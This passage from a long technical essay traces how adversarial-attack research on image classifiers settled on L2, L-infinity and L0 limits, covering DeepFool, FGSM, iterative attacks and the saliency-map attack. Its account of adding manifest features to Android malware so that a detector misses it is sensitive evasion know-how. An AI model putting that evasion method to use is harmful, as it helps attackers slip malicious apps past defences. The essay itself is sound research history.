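A network's decision boundary is curved, so DeepFool approximates the score as linear around the current image, steps to where that approximation equals zero, and repeats from there. It stops once the label changes and returns the sum of the steps. This is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.

Suppose a classifier of two-pixel images has the score f(x) = x₁² + x₂ − 1, and the attack starts at (1, 0.5), where the score is 0.5. The gradient there is (2, 1), so the first step is −(0.5/5) × (2, 1) = (−0.2, −0.1). This moves the image to (0.8, 0.4), where the score is 0.04. A second step, with the new gradient of (1.6, 1), lowers the score to about 0.0003. The steps can end up on the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total perturbation by 1.02.

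Before that last stretch, the perturbation in this example has a length of about 0.245. The closest point on the boundary, (0.794, 0.370), is about 0.244 away, so DeepFool comes close to the minimum but misses it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that their method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) gives a way to detect when a perturbation is not the smallest. The shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, and DeepFool's perturbations often do not. In the example, DeepFool changes the first pixel about twice as much as the second, whereas a perpendicular at the point it reaches would change the first only about 1.6 times as much as the second. The paper proposes a corrected method, SuperDeepFool.

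With more than two classes, the attacker may accept any wrong label. Tabacof and Valle had noted that accepting any wrong label makes the problem non-convex even for a linear classifier. DeepFool handles the linear case by calculating the distance to the boundary with every other class and taking the shortest. For a deep network, it repeats this comparison at each step. Unlike the attack by Szegedy and colleagues, it does not require the perturbed image's pixel values to stay between 0 and 1.

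### What the new measure showed

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues defined a classifier's robustness at an image as the L2 length of the smallest perturbation. To score a whole test set, they divided each length by the L2 length of the image and averaged the results. Dividing helps with images of different sizes, but it makes the score depend on brightness. A digit with 100 white pixels on black has a length of 10, while its negative, with 684 white pixels, has a length of about 26, so the same perturbation would count as 2.6 times smaller on the negative.

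They compared three attacks on six networks, including two trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Lower values mean the attack found smaller perturbations.

| Network and dataset | DeepFool | L-BFGS | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 |
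| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | not reported | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | not reported | 0.047 |

DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations than L-BFGS and was much faster. On Network in Network, it took 1.1 seconds per image, while L-BFGS took more than 50. It usually needed fewer than three steps. On ImageNet, a perturbation with an L2 norm about 1/400 to 1/500 of the image's was enough to change the classification.

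FGSM, the one-step attack, was faster still but produced much larger perturbations. On LeNet, their L2 norm was on average equal to that of the digit images. Comparing L2 norms put FGSM at a disadvantage because its step suits an L-infinity limit. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used a single ε for each dataset, the smallest that caused errors on 90% of the images, so an image close to the boundary received the same large step as one far away.

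Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used DeepFool to evaluate defences. Five further rounds of training on DeepFool's adversarial examples made the MNIST networks about 50% more robust, as measured by DeepFool itself, while training on FGSM examples sometimes reduced robustness. FGSM examples also raised the test error of Network in Network from 11.5% to 21.2%, whereas DeepFool's lowered it slightly, to 11.2%. The researchers suspected that the FGSM perturbations were too large, and robustness also fell when they doubled or tripled DeepFool's perturbations before training on them. A perturbed image can be assumed to keep its label only while the perturbation is small. They showed a 1 that comes to look like a 7 as the perturbation grows, so a network trained to classify it as a 1 learns a wrong label.

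The choice of attack could also change whether a defence appeared to work. In another training run on FGSM examples, robustness measured with DeepFool fell at first. Measurements with FGSM did not show this drop and overstated the later gains.

### L2 as the default

Nothing in DeepFool's method requires L2. To use another Lp norm with p of at least 1, one measures the distance to each linear boundary with the dual norm and changes the direction of the step to match. For L-infinity, the step becomes

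r = (|f| / ‖w‖₁) sign(w)

where f is the difference between the scores of the new class and the current one, and w is the gradient of that difference. The method does not cover L0.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the L-infinity version of DeepFool on the four smaller networks and reported that their conclusions did not change. DeepFool still found smaller perturbations than FGSM, but its advantage shrank. FGSM's perturbations were 3.5 to 5.2 times as large as DeepFool's in the main L2 comparison and 1.9 to 3 times as large in L-infinity, so part of the original gap came from the choice of norm.

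The early papers that used L2 gave no reason for making it the default. When Carlini and Wagner listed the three common distances in 2016, they credited other researchers with arguments for L0 and L-infinity. For L2, they noted only that it "was used in the initial adversarial example work".

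## 2014 to 2017: L-infinity and the argument from linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues gave two arguments for limiting the L-infinity norm, whereas Szegedy and colleagues never explained their use of L2. The first argument, based on the precision of digital images, favours L-infinity but justifies only very small changes. The second, based on linear models with many inputs, covers larger changes but works just as well for L2.

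### Changes too small to record

Many digital images store each colour value in 8 bits, so they lose any detail finer than 1/255 of the range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is not rational for a classifier to treat two inputs differently if every coordinate differs by less than this precision. For well-separated classes, they expected the classifier to give x and x + δ the same label if ‖δ‖∞ < ε, where ε is small enough that the sensor or file format would discard the change.

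L-infinity suits this argument because a file format rounds each value separately. Rounding removes a change of a fifth of a grey level whether it affects one pixel of an MNIST digit or all 784. No L2 limit has the same effect. To stop any single pixel from moving by more than one level, the L2 radius could be at most one level. That would rule out a change of a fifth of a level to all 784 pixels, which has an L2 length of 5.6 levels.

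The rule is slightly too generous, since a change of 0.6 levels rounds up to a full one. It is also of little use for describing attackers who have to submit an image file, because a file that discards the perturbation is just the original image. Goodfellow, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) note in *cleverhans v0.1* that some perturbations fool a model that accepts 32-bit numbers even though an 8-bit image cannot hold them. An attacker could use these only by feeding numbers directly into the model. The precision argument is therefore better as a standard for how a sensible classifier should behave than as a limit on real attackers.

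### Many small changes that add up

The linearity argument starts from a linear score, w·x. If an L-infinity bound lets each pixel change by at most ε, the perturbation that raises the score most is ε sign(w), which Goodfellow and colleagues write without the ε. It raises the score by εmn, where n is the number of coordinates in the image and m is the average absolute value of the weights. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

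A colour photograph with 150,528 coordinates has 192 times as many coordinates as an MNIST digit. With ε = 0.01, which is about 2.5 grey levels, the score rises by 7.84m for the digit and by about 1,505m for the photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that even a simple linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough coordinates. Researchers had previously attributed adversarial examples to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting.

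When every weight has absolute value m, an L2 perturbation of length ρ can raise the score by up to ρm√n, so the same growth occurs under L2 if ρ grows with √n. The budgets in this table all have the same effect on the digit.

| Budget | Rise for 784 coordinates | Rise for 150,528 coordinates | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, ε = 0.01 | 7.84m | about 1,505m | 192 times |
| L2, fixed radius of 0.28 | 7.84m | about 109m | about 14 times |
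| L2, radius of 0.01√n | 7.84m | about 1,505m | 192 times |

The effect grows in proportion to n because the attacker gets a fixed amount of change per pixel. Szegedy and colleagues had reported L2 distances as root-mean-square changes per pixel. If that figure is held constant, the L2 radius grows with √n and the effect again grows in proportion to n. The same is true of an L0 attacker who may change 1% of the pixels. The linearity argument explains why small changes to every pixel can do much damage, but it gives no reason to measure them with L-infinity.

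Whether the attack succeeds also depends on how large the rise in the score is relative to the original score. Suppose we enlarge a digit by replacing each pixel with four identical copies and give each copy the original pixel's weight. The attack now has four times the effect, but the original score is also four times as large, so the attack needs the same ε to succeed. Extra pixels help the attacker if the positive and negative contributions from an ordinary image largely cancel, because the attacker's changes all push the score in the same direction.

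### One step along the sign of the gradient

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that they were close enough for the same attack to work. Designers favour units that behave linearly over much of their range because they make networks easier to train. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the training loss J as linear near the image x, with its gradient in place of the weights. The best L-infinity perturbation is then ε times the sign of the gradient, which gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

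x_adv = x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the correct label. FGSM calculates the gradient once, whereas L-BFGS calculates it many times, so FGSM is cheap enough to run throughout training. The saving comes from taking a single step and not from the choice of norm, since a step along the normalized gradient, which suits L2, costs the same.

Goodfellow and colleagues first showed that FGSM with ε = 0.007 changed how GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, classified a photograph. They then measured error rates on whole test sets with larger values of ε.

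| Model | Dataset | ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout network is built from units that output the largest of several linear functions. A radial basis function (RBF) network is confident only near patterns it has learned, and its confidence was very low on the FGSM examples it misclassified. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this contrast between the two networks as support for their linearity explanation, but RBF networks also generalized poorly.

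### From invisible changes to faint ink

The value of 0.007 comes from the precision argument. It is one grey level on GoogLeNet's input scale, whereas one level on a scale from 0 to 1 would be about 0.004. Goodfellow and colleagues give no reason for using 0.1 on CIFAR-10. They had preprocessed those images to have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so 0.1 lets each value change by a fifth of a standard deviation.

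Goodfellow and colleagues use 0.25 for MNIST, a change of about 64 grey levels that is plainly visible, so precision cannot justify it. They argue in a footnote that MNIST images are nearly binary, with each pixel roughly encoding "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should handle changes within a range of width 0.5, or 0.25 in either direction. They add that people can read the altered digits without difficulty.

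For MNIST digits, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues only that the digit stays the same, and no longer that the changes are too small to record. With an ε of 0.25, a black pixel can rise to 0.25 and a white one can fall to 0.75, and the two are still easy to tell apart. Like the earlier argument, this one treats each pixel separately, so it fits L-infinity, but it would justify an ε of 0.4 just as well. It doesn't apply to photographs, where intermediate brightness levels matter.

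### Training against the attack

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation in the L-infinity ball exactly. With labels y of +1 or −1, the ordinary loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), which falls as the margin y(w·x + b) grows. An attacker can reduce the margin by at most ε‖w‖₁, so the loss under attack is

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

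The formula in the 2014 paper also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which must be a slip, since the attack would then help the classifier whenever y = −1.

The extra term resembles L1 regularization, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep the weights small. L1 regularization adds the same penalty whatever the margin, but the adversarial term sits inside the exponential, so its effect fades when the margin is large. Suppose ε‖w‖₁ = 2. For an image with a margin of 3, the attack raises the loss from 0.049 to 0.313. With a margin of 10, the loss is only 0.0003 even under attack.

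Goodfellow and colleagues found that this difference mattered in practice. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well for maxout networks on MNIST. When they applied L1 regularization to the first layer instead, even a coefficient of 0.0025 left the network with more than 5% error on its training set. Smaller coefficients allowed it to train but brought no benefit.

For deep networks, they gave equal weight to the loss on ordinary images and the loss on FGSM examples:

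½J(θ, x, y) + ½J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy generated new adversarial examples throughout training, using the network's current weights. A maxout network trained this way misclassified 17.9% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% without adversarial training. Its average error on ordinary test digits was 0.78%, versus 1.14% for a network of the same size trained without adversarial examples.

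Training on random noise of the same size did not help. Networks trained on images with every pixel randomly raised or lowered by ε still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, and those trained with uniform noise between −ε and ε misclassified 90.4%. Random noise has no preferred direction, so on average it doesn't change a linear score.

The 17.9% figure measures performance against the one-step attack used in training, not robustness to stronger attacks in the same ball. When the trained network misclassified an adversarial example, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

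Goodfellow and colleagues also tried perturbations that did not use the sign of the gradient. In one, they treated the image as a vector and rotated it by a small angle towards the gradient, which changes the pixel values but does not turn the picture. This reliably produced adversarial examples. In another, they added a scaled copy of the gradient, which is the best step under an L2 limit.

Rotations and scaled gradients have an advantage in training because they change smoothly as the network's weights change. The sign function is flat everywhere except for a jump at zero, so gradient descent can't account for how FGSM's perturbation changes with the weights. Even so, training on the smooth perturbations had a much weaker regularizing effect than training on FGSM's. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the smooth perturbations might be easier to resist. They gave no figures and did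 not match the attacks' budgets, so the comparison is weak evidence for preferring L-infinity.

### Testing the linear explanation

If deep networks behave much like linear classifiers, the two should make similar mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving a linear softmax classifier adversarial examples made for a maxout network. When both models made a mistake, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout network and an RBF network. This is evidence that the maxout network behaves partly linearly, but it does not show that the loss stays linear over the length of an FGSM step.

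*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested that assumption directly. A ReLU network divides its input space into many regions and is exactly linear within each one, but its gradient can change at the borders. The paper introduced a method that finds every region along a straight line between two inputs, and applied it to MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

They drew lines from test images to FGSM versions that the network misclassified, and compared them with lines to versions with random perturbations of the same size. The FGSM lines crossed many regions, so the network was not linear over the whole step. In one set of results for normally trained networks, the FGSM lines crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as the random lines.

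Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledged that this test was stricter than necessary, because neighbouring regions might have almost the same gradient. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, and found an average error of more than 250%. They concluded that their results falsified the core assumption of the linear explanation. They cited a 2016 paper by Tanay and Griffin for the theoretical side of the debate.

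They also found that networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer regions, so these networks were more linear than ordinary ones. This counts against the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A linear function can be robust if its slope is small, so linearity alone can't be the cause. FGSM can also succeed when the loss is far from linear, since its step only has to raise the loss enough to cause an error.

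### Many small steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned FGSM into an iterative attack, which they called the basic iterative method. It takes small signed steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

X₀ = X, and Xₖ₊₁ = Clip(Xₖ + α sign(∇J(Xₖ, y)))

The Clip function keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255. With ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, and one that starts at 250 must stay between 242 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one grey level per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. The PGD attack of 2017 differs mainly in starting from a random point within ε of the original image.

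ImageNet has 1,000 classes, some of them very similar, so an attack may only cause a network to misclassify one breed of sled dog as another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore added a version of their attack that steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" tested the attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, using all 50,000 validation images. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest values of ε, but accuracy then stayed at about the same level until ε reached 32. This result is hard to reconcile with a nearly linear loss, because larger steps should then cause more errors. The least-likely-class attack caused errors on most images even at a relatively small ε.

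Kurakin and colleagues limited their remaining experiments to ε ≤ 16. They explained that people perceive such changes only as slight noise, if at all, and that the attacks already caused many errors within this range. They based this limit on what people can see rather than on the precision of 8-bit files, which discard only differences much smaller than 16 grey levels.

In those experiments, Kurakin and colleagues printed the altered images, photographed them with a phone and found that the network still misclassified a large share. Their attack could change every pixel, but only slightly. They contrasted it with one by Sharif and colleagues, who had put adversarial patterns on the frames of a pair of glasses and so could make large changes, but only to the pixels on the frames.

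### A norm with a citation

Later in 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio applied adversarial training to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They usually required the L-infinity norm of the perturbation to stay below ε, "as done by Goodfellow et al.", and gave no further argument for the norm.

They did try training on L2-normalized gradient steps in an appendix. The resulting network classified only 22.5% of images correctly under a signed attack with ε = 16, compared with about 72% for networks trained on signed steps towards a wrong class. The comparison favoured signed steps, because the test used a signed attack and the printed formulas make signed steps much longer. On a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the usual input for Inception v3, a signed step with ε = 16 has an L2 length of about 8,300 grey levels, while the L2 step has a length of 16.

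Their main results also showed that a network can resist one-step attacks and still fail against iterative ones. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 29.5% to 73.9% against a one-step attack with ε = 16. Against the iterative least-likely-class attack, which searches the same norm ball more effectively, the trained network's accuracy was 1.5%, hardly better than the 0.7% of an ordinary network.

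Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained on FGSM examples classified 87.0% of FGSM images correctly at ε = 16, but only 76.6% of unaltered ones. They called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to calculate its step, and they believed the network had learned to recognize the resulting pattern, so they recommended one-step attacks that do not use the correct label. They also found the effect in the adversarially trained MNIST classifier from 2014, but it was small, with 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3.

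### Software and a competition

OpenAI and Pennsylvania State University developed CleverHans, a free software library of standard attacks, so that researchers could compare their results. Version 0.1 included only one attack, FGSM. *cleverhans v0.1* recommends that users report the attack and its settings, and gives the example "fgsm with eps of 0.3". A researcher who followed this example in 2016 was testing against an L-infinity limit, whether or not that limit suited the application.

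The following year, Google Brain organized a competition for attacks and defences at NIPS, a major machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the organizers divided the images into batches of 100 and randomly assigned each batch a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 grey levels. After each attack ran, their software moved any image that had left the L-infinity ball back into it. They supplied FGSM as a baseline attack.

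The final round had 156 attacks, 107 defences and 5,000 secret test images, so there could be up to 780,000 altered images. That is far too many for people to inspect, but a program can check and enforce an L-infinity limit pixel by pixel. This may have made the norm attractive, but Kurakin and colleagues give no reason for it in their description of the rules. *CAAD 2018* (2018) describes a contest with the same three tracks and a limit of 4 to 16 grey levels, and says the limit was meant to keep the distortions visually imperceptible.

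The winning defence correctly classified 95.3% of the images on average across the attacks that counted towards its score, but only 11.8% under the attack that worked best against it. Kurakin and colleagues also warned that training against L-infinity attacks may not protect a model from large changes to background pixels, even when a person would not find the altered images hard to classify.

In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio chose an upper limit of ε = 16 based on how the perturbed images looked. By 2018, this limit had become a convention. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) calls it "the standard norm ball size" in an appendix that estimates what share of all possible images lies close to an ImageNet test image.

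### Goodfellow's case against L2

When Carlini and Wagner listed the common distances in 2016, they cited a book chapter by David Warde-Farley and Goodfellow as the argument for L-infinity. Goodfellow (2018) later made his own case under the heading "Why not to use L2" in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the slides and notes for a keynote lecture.

He started from the problem of testing a classifier on unlabelled images. Labelling every altered image by hand would be slow and expensive, so a researcher can instead assume that an image close to a labelled one has the same label. The 2014 paper had already described adversarial training in similar terms, as learning from a labeller that copies labels from nearby points.

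For this purpose, ε should be as large as possible without changing the correct label, so that the test covers more images. Goodfellow called it a common misconception that perturbations should be imperceptible. The best norm lets the ε-ball grow furthest before it includes images of another class.

To compare norms, he looked for the closest pairs of MNIST digits from different classes. He left out the 1s because many look like 7s. He then took a 4 and added random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, which left it recognizable.

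| Pair | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7, closest in L0 | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| 7 and 9, closest in L1 | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| 4 and 9, closest in L2 | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| 4 and 9, closest in L-infinity | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| 4 and the same 4 with noise | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

By L2 distance, the noisy 4 is 4.8 from the original, while one of the 9s is only 2.83 from its nearest 4. An L2 ball large enough to include the noise could therefore include digits of another class. By L-infinity distance, the noisy 4 is 0.3 from the original and the closest digit of another class is 0.76 away, so a ball can include the noise and exclude the other digit. Goodfellow explained that an L-infinity limit stops the attacker from concentrating the whole change on a few pixels to completely erase or draw ink.

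The L-infinity ball also better meets his standard of covering as many images as possible. In 784 dimensions, a cube with ε = 0.3 has more than 10¹²⁰ times the volume of an L2 ball with a radius of 2.83. Volume is a crude measure, though, because almost all of the extra images are digits covered in noise.

Goodfellow considered L-infinity relevant mainly to recognizing objects in images, and suggested that tests of malware detectors should use changes that preserve what the code does. He described the norm ball as a "toy game" for basic research and as unrepresentative of most real attacks.

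The comparison also depends on the kind of change. Uniform noise spreads evenly over all the pixels, so it is small in L-infinity. Goodfellow acknowledged that L0 and L1 can do better in other examples and that he mostly wanted to discourage L2. If a single black pixel in the corner of a 4 turns white, the digit is still readable, but the L-infinity distance is 1, greater than the 0.76 between the closest 4 and 9. The L0 distance is also 1, but the closest digits of different classes are 63 pixels apart.

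## 2015 to 2017: L0 and the saliency-map attack

An attacker limited only in the number of pixels he can change may change each one by any amount, even from black to white. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) built an attack on deep networks around this kind of limit in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. They treated the subject as a security problem and began with a taxonomy of attackers' goals and knowledge.

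An attacker's easiest goal is to make the network less confident, and the next easiest is to cause any error. A harder goal is to create an input from scratch, such as a pattern of specks, that the network assigns to a class the attacker has chosen. The hardest is to alter an existing input so that the network assigns it to a chosen class. The attacker may have the training data and the whole network, or may have seen only some inputs and the network's outputs for them. Papernot and colleagues pursued the hardest goal and assumed that the attacker knows the network's structure and weights.

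The formal problem, a targeted minimum-norm attack, addresses how far the attacker may change the input, which neither scale covers. Papernot and colleagues leave the norm open and require only that it be "appropriate to compare the DNN inputs" (DNN stands for deep neural network). In their experiments they report "distortion", the percentage of pixels changed, which is the L0 distance divided by the number of pixels. The paper does not use the term L0, but by 2016 Carlini and Wagner were describing the attack as optimized for L0 distance.

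Carlini and Wagner credit the argument for L0 to a second paper, by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, which introduced defensive distillation. The paper also counts altered features, but the distance metrics it gives as examples are L1 and L2. It also describes FGSM as effectively minimizing the Euclidean distance, although FGSM takes the best step under an L-infinity limit. Researchers had evidently not yet settled on today's labels.

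The first paper gives a practical reason for altering few features. Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on images, but they expected that altering few features would make it much easier to attack inputs such as malware, which are harder to modify than images.

### How the attack chooses pixels

Carlini and Wagner call the method the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA). It first computes the forward derivative, or Jacobian, a table of how fast each network output changes as each input changes. For an MNIST digit and ten classes, the table has 7,840 entries, whereas the loss gradient that FGSM uses has 784.

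Papernot and colleagues illustrated the idea with a tiny network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 increases the output from 0.11 to 0.95. The derivative is large in this narrow region and small elsewhere, so an attacker can use it to find the inputs worth changing.

The second step turns the Jacobian into a saliency map, which gives each pixel a score. For pixel i and target class t, let αᵢ be the derivative of the target's output and βᵢ the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs. If the attacker is brightening pixels, the score is

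Sᵢ = αᵢ × |βᵢ| if αᵢ > 0 and βᵢ < 0, and otherwise 0

A pixel therefore gets a nonzero saliency score only if brightening it raises the target class's output and lowers the total of the other classes' outputs. Papernot and colleagues took the derivatives one layer before the network converts its outputs into probabilities, because the conversion produces extreme values. The outputs of that earlier layer can all rise together, so both conditions are needed. With probabilities, the second condition would be redundant, because they add up to 1 and the others must fall when the target rises.

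Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack adds the derivatives of two pixels and scores the pair. One pixel can then compensate when the other narrowly fails a condition. The following invented Jacobian has four pixels and three classes, and the attacker wants the network to read a 3 as an 8.

| Pixel | Output for 8 (α) | Output for 3 | Output for 5 | Sum for 3 and 5 (β) | Score alone |
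|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −3 | −1 | −4 | 4 |
| C | −1 | −4 | −2 | −6 | 0 |
| D | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

B is the best pixel on its own. A fails because it raises the other classes overall, and C fails because it lowers the target. Together, A and C have α = 4 and β = −5, for a score of 20, the highest of any pair, so the attack picks them even though it would reject each one separately. A and B score 18, B and D score 15, C and D score 7, and the other two pairs score zero.

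The attack then sets both pixels to full intensity, removes them from the search and computes a new Jacobian, since the old one is accurate only for small changes. It stops when the network outputs the target label, the attack reaches the distortion limit or no pixels remain. Because it never undoes a choice, it may change more pixels than necessary.

Carlini and Wagner pointed out another weakness, which is that the score adds up a pixel's effects on the other classes without regard to how likely those classes are. If a pixel raises the target by 10 but raises the least likely class by 15, the attack rejects it, even though that class is too far behind to compete with the target.

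### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on a version of LeNet, an early image-recognition network, that classified 99.41% of MNIST test digits correctly. They took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and tried to turn every image into each of the nine other digits, which made 270,000 attempts.

The saliency-map attack, which brightened pixels, succeeded in 97.10% of attempts. Successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784, and each took less than a second. A version that darkened pixels succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. The digits were white on black, so brightening pixels added to their strokes, which may be why 1s were among the hardest targets to reach.

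Papernot and colleagues raised pixels to full intensity because they wanted to change as few pixels as possible and had found that smaller increases required changing more of them.

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* set the maximum distortion at 14.5%, because higher limits hardly improved the success rate. Since the attack changes two pixels at a time, this allows 56 pairs, or 112 pixels. Goodfellow's later comparison of MNIST digits found a 3 and a 7 that differ at only 63 pixels, so an attacker with a budget of 112 could turn some real digits into others. However, an attacker who can only brighten pixels has less freedom, and the attack changed an average of 32 pixels, well below 63.

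Papernot and colleagues also tried training against the attack. After they added 18,000 adversarial examples to the training set, the attack's success rate fell by 7.2% and its average distortion rose by 37.5%. They called this analysis preliminary.

### Could people still read the digits?

People should still give an adversarial example its original label, so Papernot and colleagues tested this with participants recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They report 349 participants, but the groups in the three experiments add up to 461, so some people may have taken part more than once. Participants saw digits and said whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one.

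| Images shown | Participants | Recognized as a digit | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 74 | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Altered at full intensity, below 14.29% distortion | 184, shared with the next row | 95% | 90% |
| Altered at full intensity, above 14.29% distortion | 184, shared with the previous row | not stated | 71% |
| Altered at various intensities | 203 | 96% | 95% |

The threshold of 14.29% equals 112 pixels, so the study partly supports the attack's limit. Most people could still read the digits, but the error rate roughly doubled, from about 5% to 10%. In the intensity experiment, participants did about as well as on unaltered digits when pixels changed by up to 0.7 in either direction, and slightly worse when pixels changed by 1. The attack still used the full change of 1 because that meant changing fewer pixels.

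Papernot and colleagues also wrote that people cannot perceive the perturbations. They did not test this, since they never asked participants whether an image looked altered. White specks on a black background are easy to see, and *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) reproduced an image in which the saliency-map attack had changed about 4% of the pixels to show how obvious the changes can be. A program can also detect them. In Papernot and colleagues' experiments, the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in adversarial images than in ordinary ones.

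In their distillation experiments, Papernot and colleagues soon applied the limit of 112 to the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 as well. They reasoned that people or anomaly detectors might notice larger changes, and for people they cited the earlier paper, whose participants had seen only digits. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so the limit allowed changes to 3.6% of the input, compared with 14.3% for a digit image.

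### Counting features in malware

In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), Grosse, Papernot and colleagues carried out the kind of attack anticipated in the 2015 paper. They trained networks on DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. They represented each app as 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests access to the camera.

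An attacker can't add half a feature, and removing one might break the malware. Grosse and colleagues therefore only added features, and only ones declared in the app's manifest, a file that lists its components and the permissions it needs. Each addition takes one line and, they argued, doesn't interfere with what the app does.

Their attack computes how quickly each absent feature would raise the network's probability that the app is harmless, adds the feature with the largest derivative, and repeats. It doesn't need pairs or the second saliency condition, because with only two classes, raising the probability of one lowers that of the other. The derivative predicts the effect of a change less reliably than it would for small changes to pixels, because each added feature jumps from 0 to 1.

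Grosse and colleagues rejected L-infinity because their features are only 0 or 1, so every change has size 1. They named L1 as their norm, which for such features equals the L0 count, as it did for the words in a spam filter. They allowed 20 additions so that an average malicious app would still have an ordinary number of features. In DREBIN, that app would go from 62 features to 82, and a quarter of malicious apps have more than about 83.

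The networks with two hidden layers of 200 units caught most of the malware before the attack. The attack made them miss between 63% and 78% of the malicious apps they had caught, depending on the share of malware in the training batches. It added 11 to 15 features on average. Across all the networks tested, the attack's success rate ranged from 35% to 84%.

In this setting, the count is the number of lines added to a file. It can leave out the size of each change because all changes are the same size. In a photograph, however, a change can be anything from one grey level to 255.

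### Why L0 is hard to optimize

Scoring pairs takes much more computation as images grow. An MNIST digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels. In a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, JSMA treats each of the 268,203 colour values as a separate feature, which gives about 36 billion pairs. Carlini and Wagner estimated that each step would take 2³⁶ operations, and they could not run the attack on ImageNet. When they dropped the search over pairs, its success rate fell sharply. They list a 0% success rate for JSMA on ImageNet because the attack needed too much computation to run, so the figure is not evidence that the networks resisted L0 attacks.

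Checking every possible set of pixels is infeasible even for small images. L2 and L-infinity attacks avoid this search by following a gradient, but the L0 distance has no useful gradient because it changes only in whole numbers. If an attacker adds the number of changed pixels to the loss as a penalty, the penalty has no effect on gradient descent, which changes every pixel.

PGD returns to the allowed set after each step. This is easy to compute for L0, but it can keep the search from switching to better pixels. Suppose an attacker may change only one pixel and has already raised the first by 0.7. The next gradient step would raise the first by another 0.01 and the second by 0.05. To stay within the budget, he keeps the larger total change, 0.71, and undoes the change to the second pixel. This repeats at every later step, so he never switches to the second pixel, even though the loss rises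 five times as fast there.

JSMA avoids these problems by choosing pixels greedily, while Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack uses an L2 attack to rule pixels out. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) compared the two approaches and found that the saliency-map variants were at least 54 times faster, but that the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded more often and changed fewer pixels. JSMA's average of 32 changed pixels is therefore an upper estimate of how many an attacker has to change.

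### One pixel

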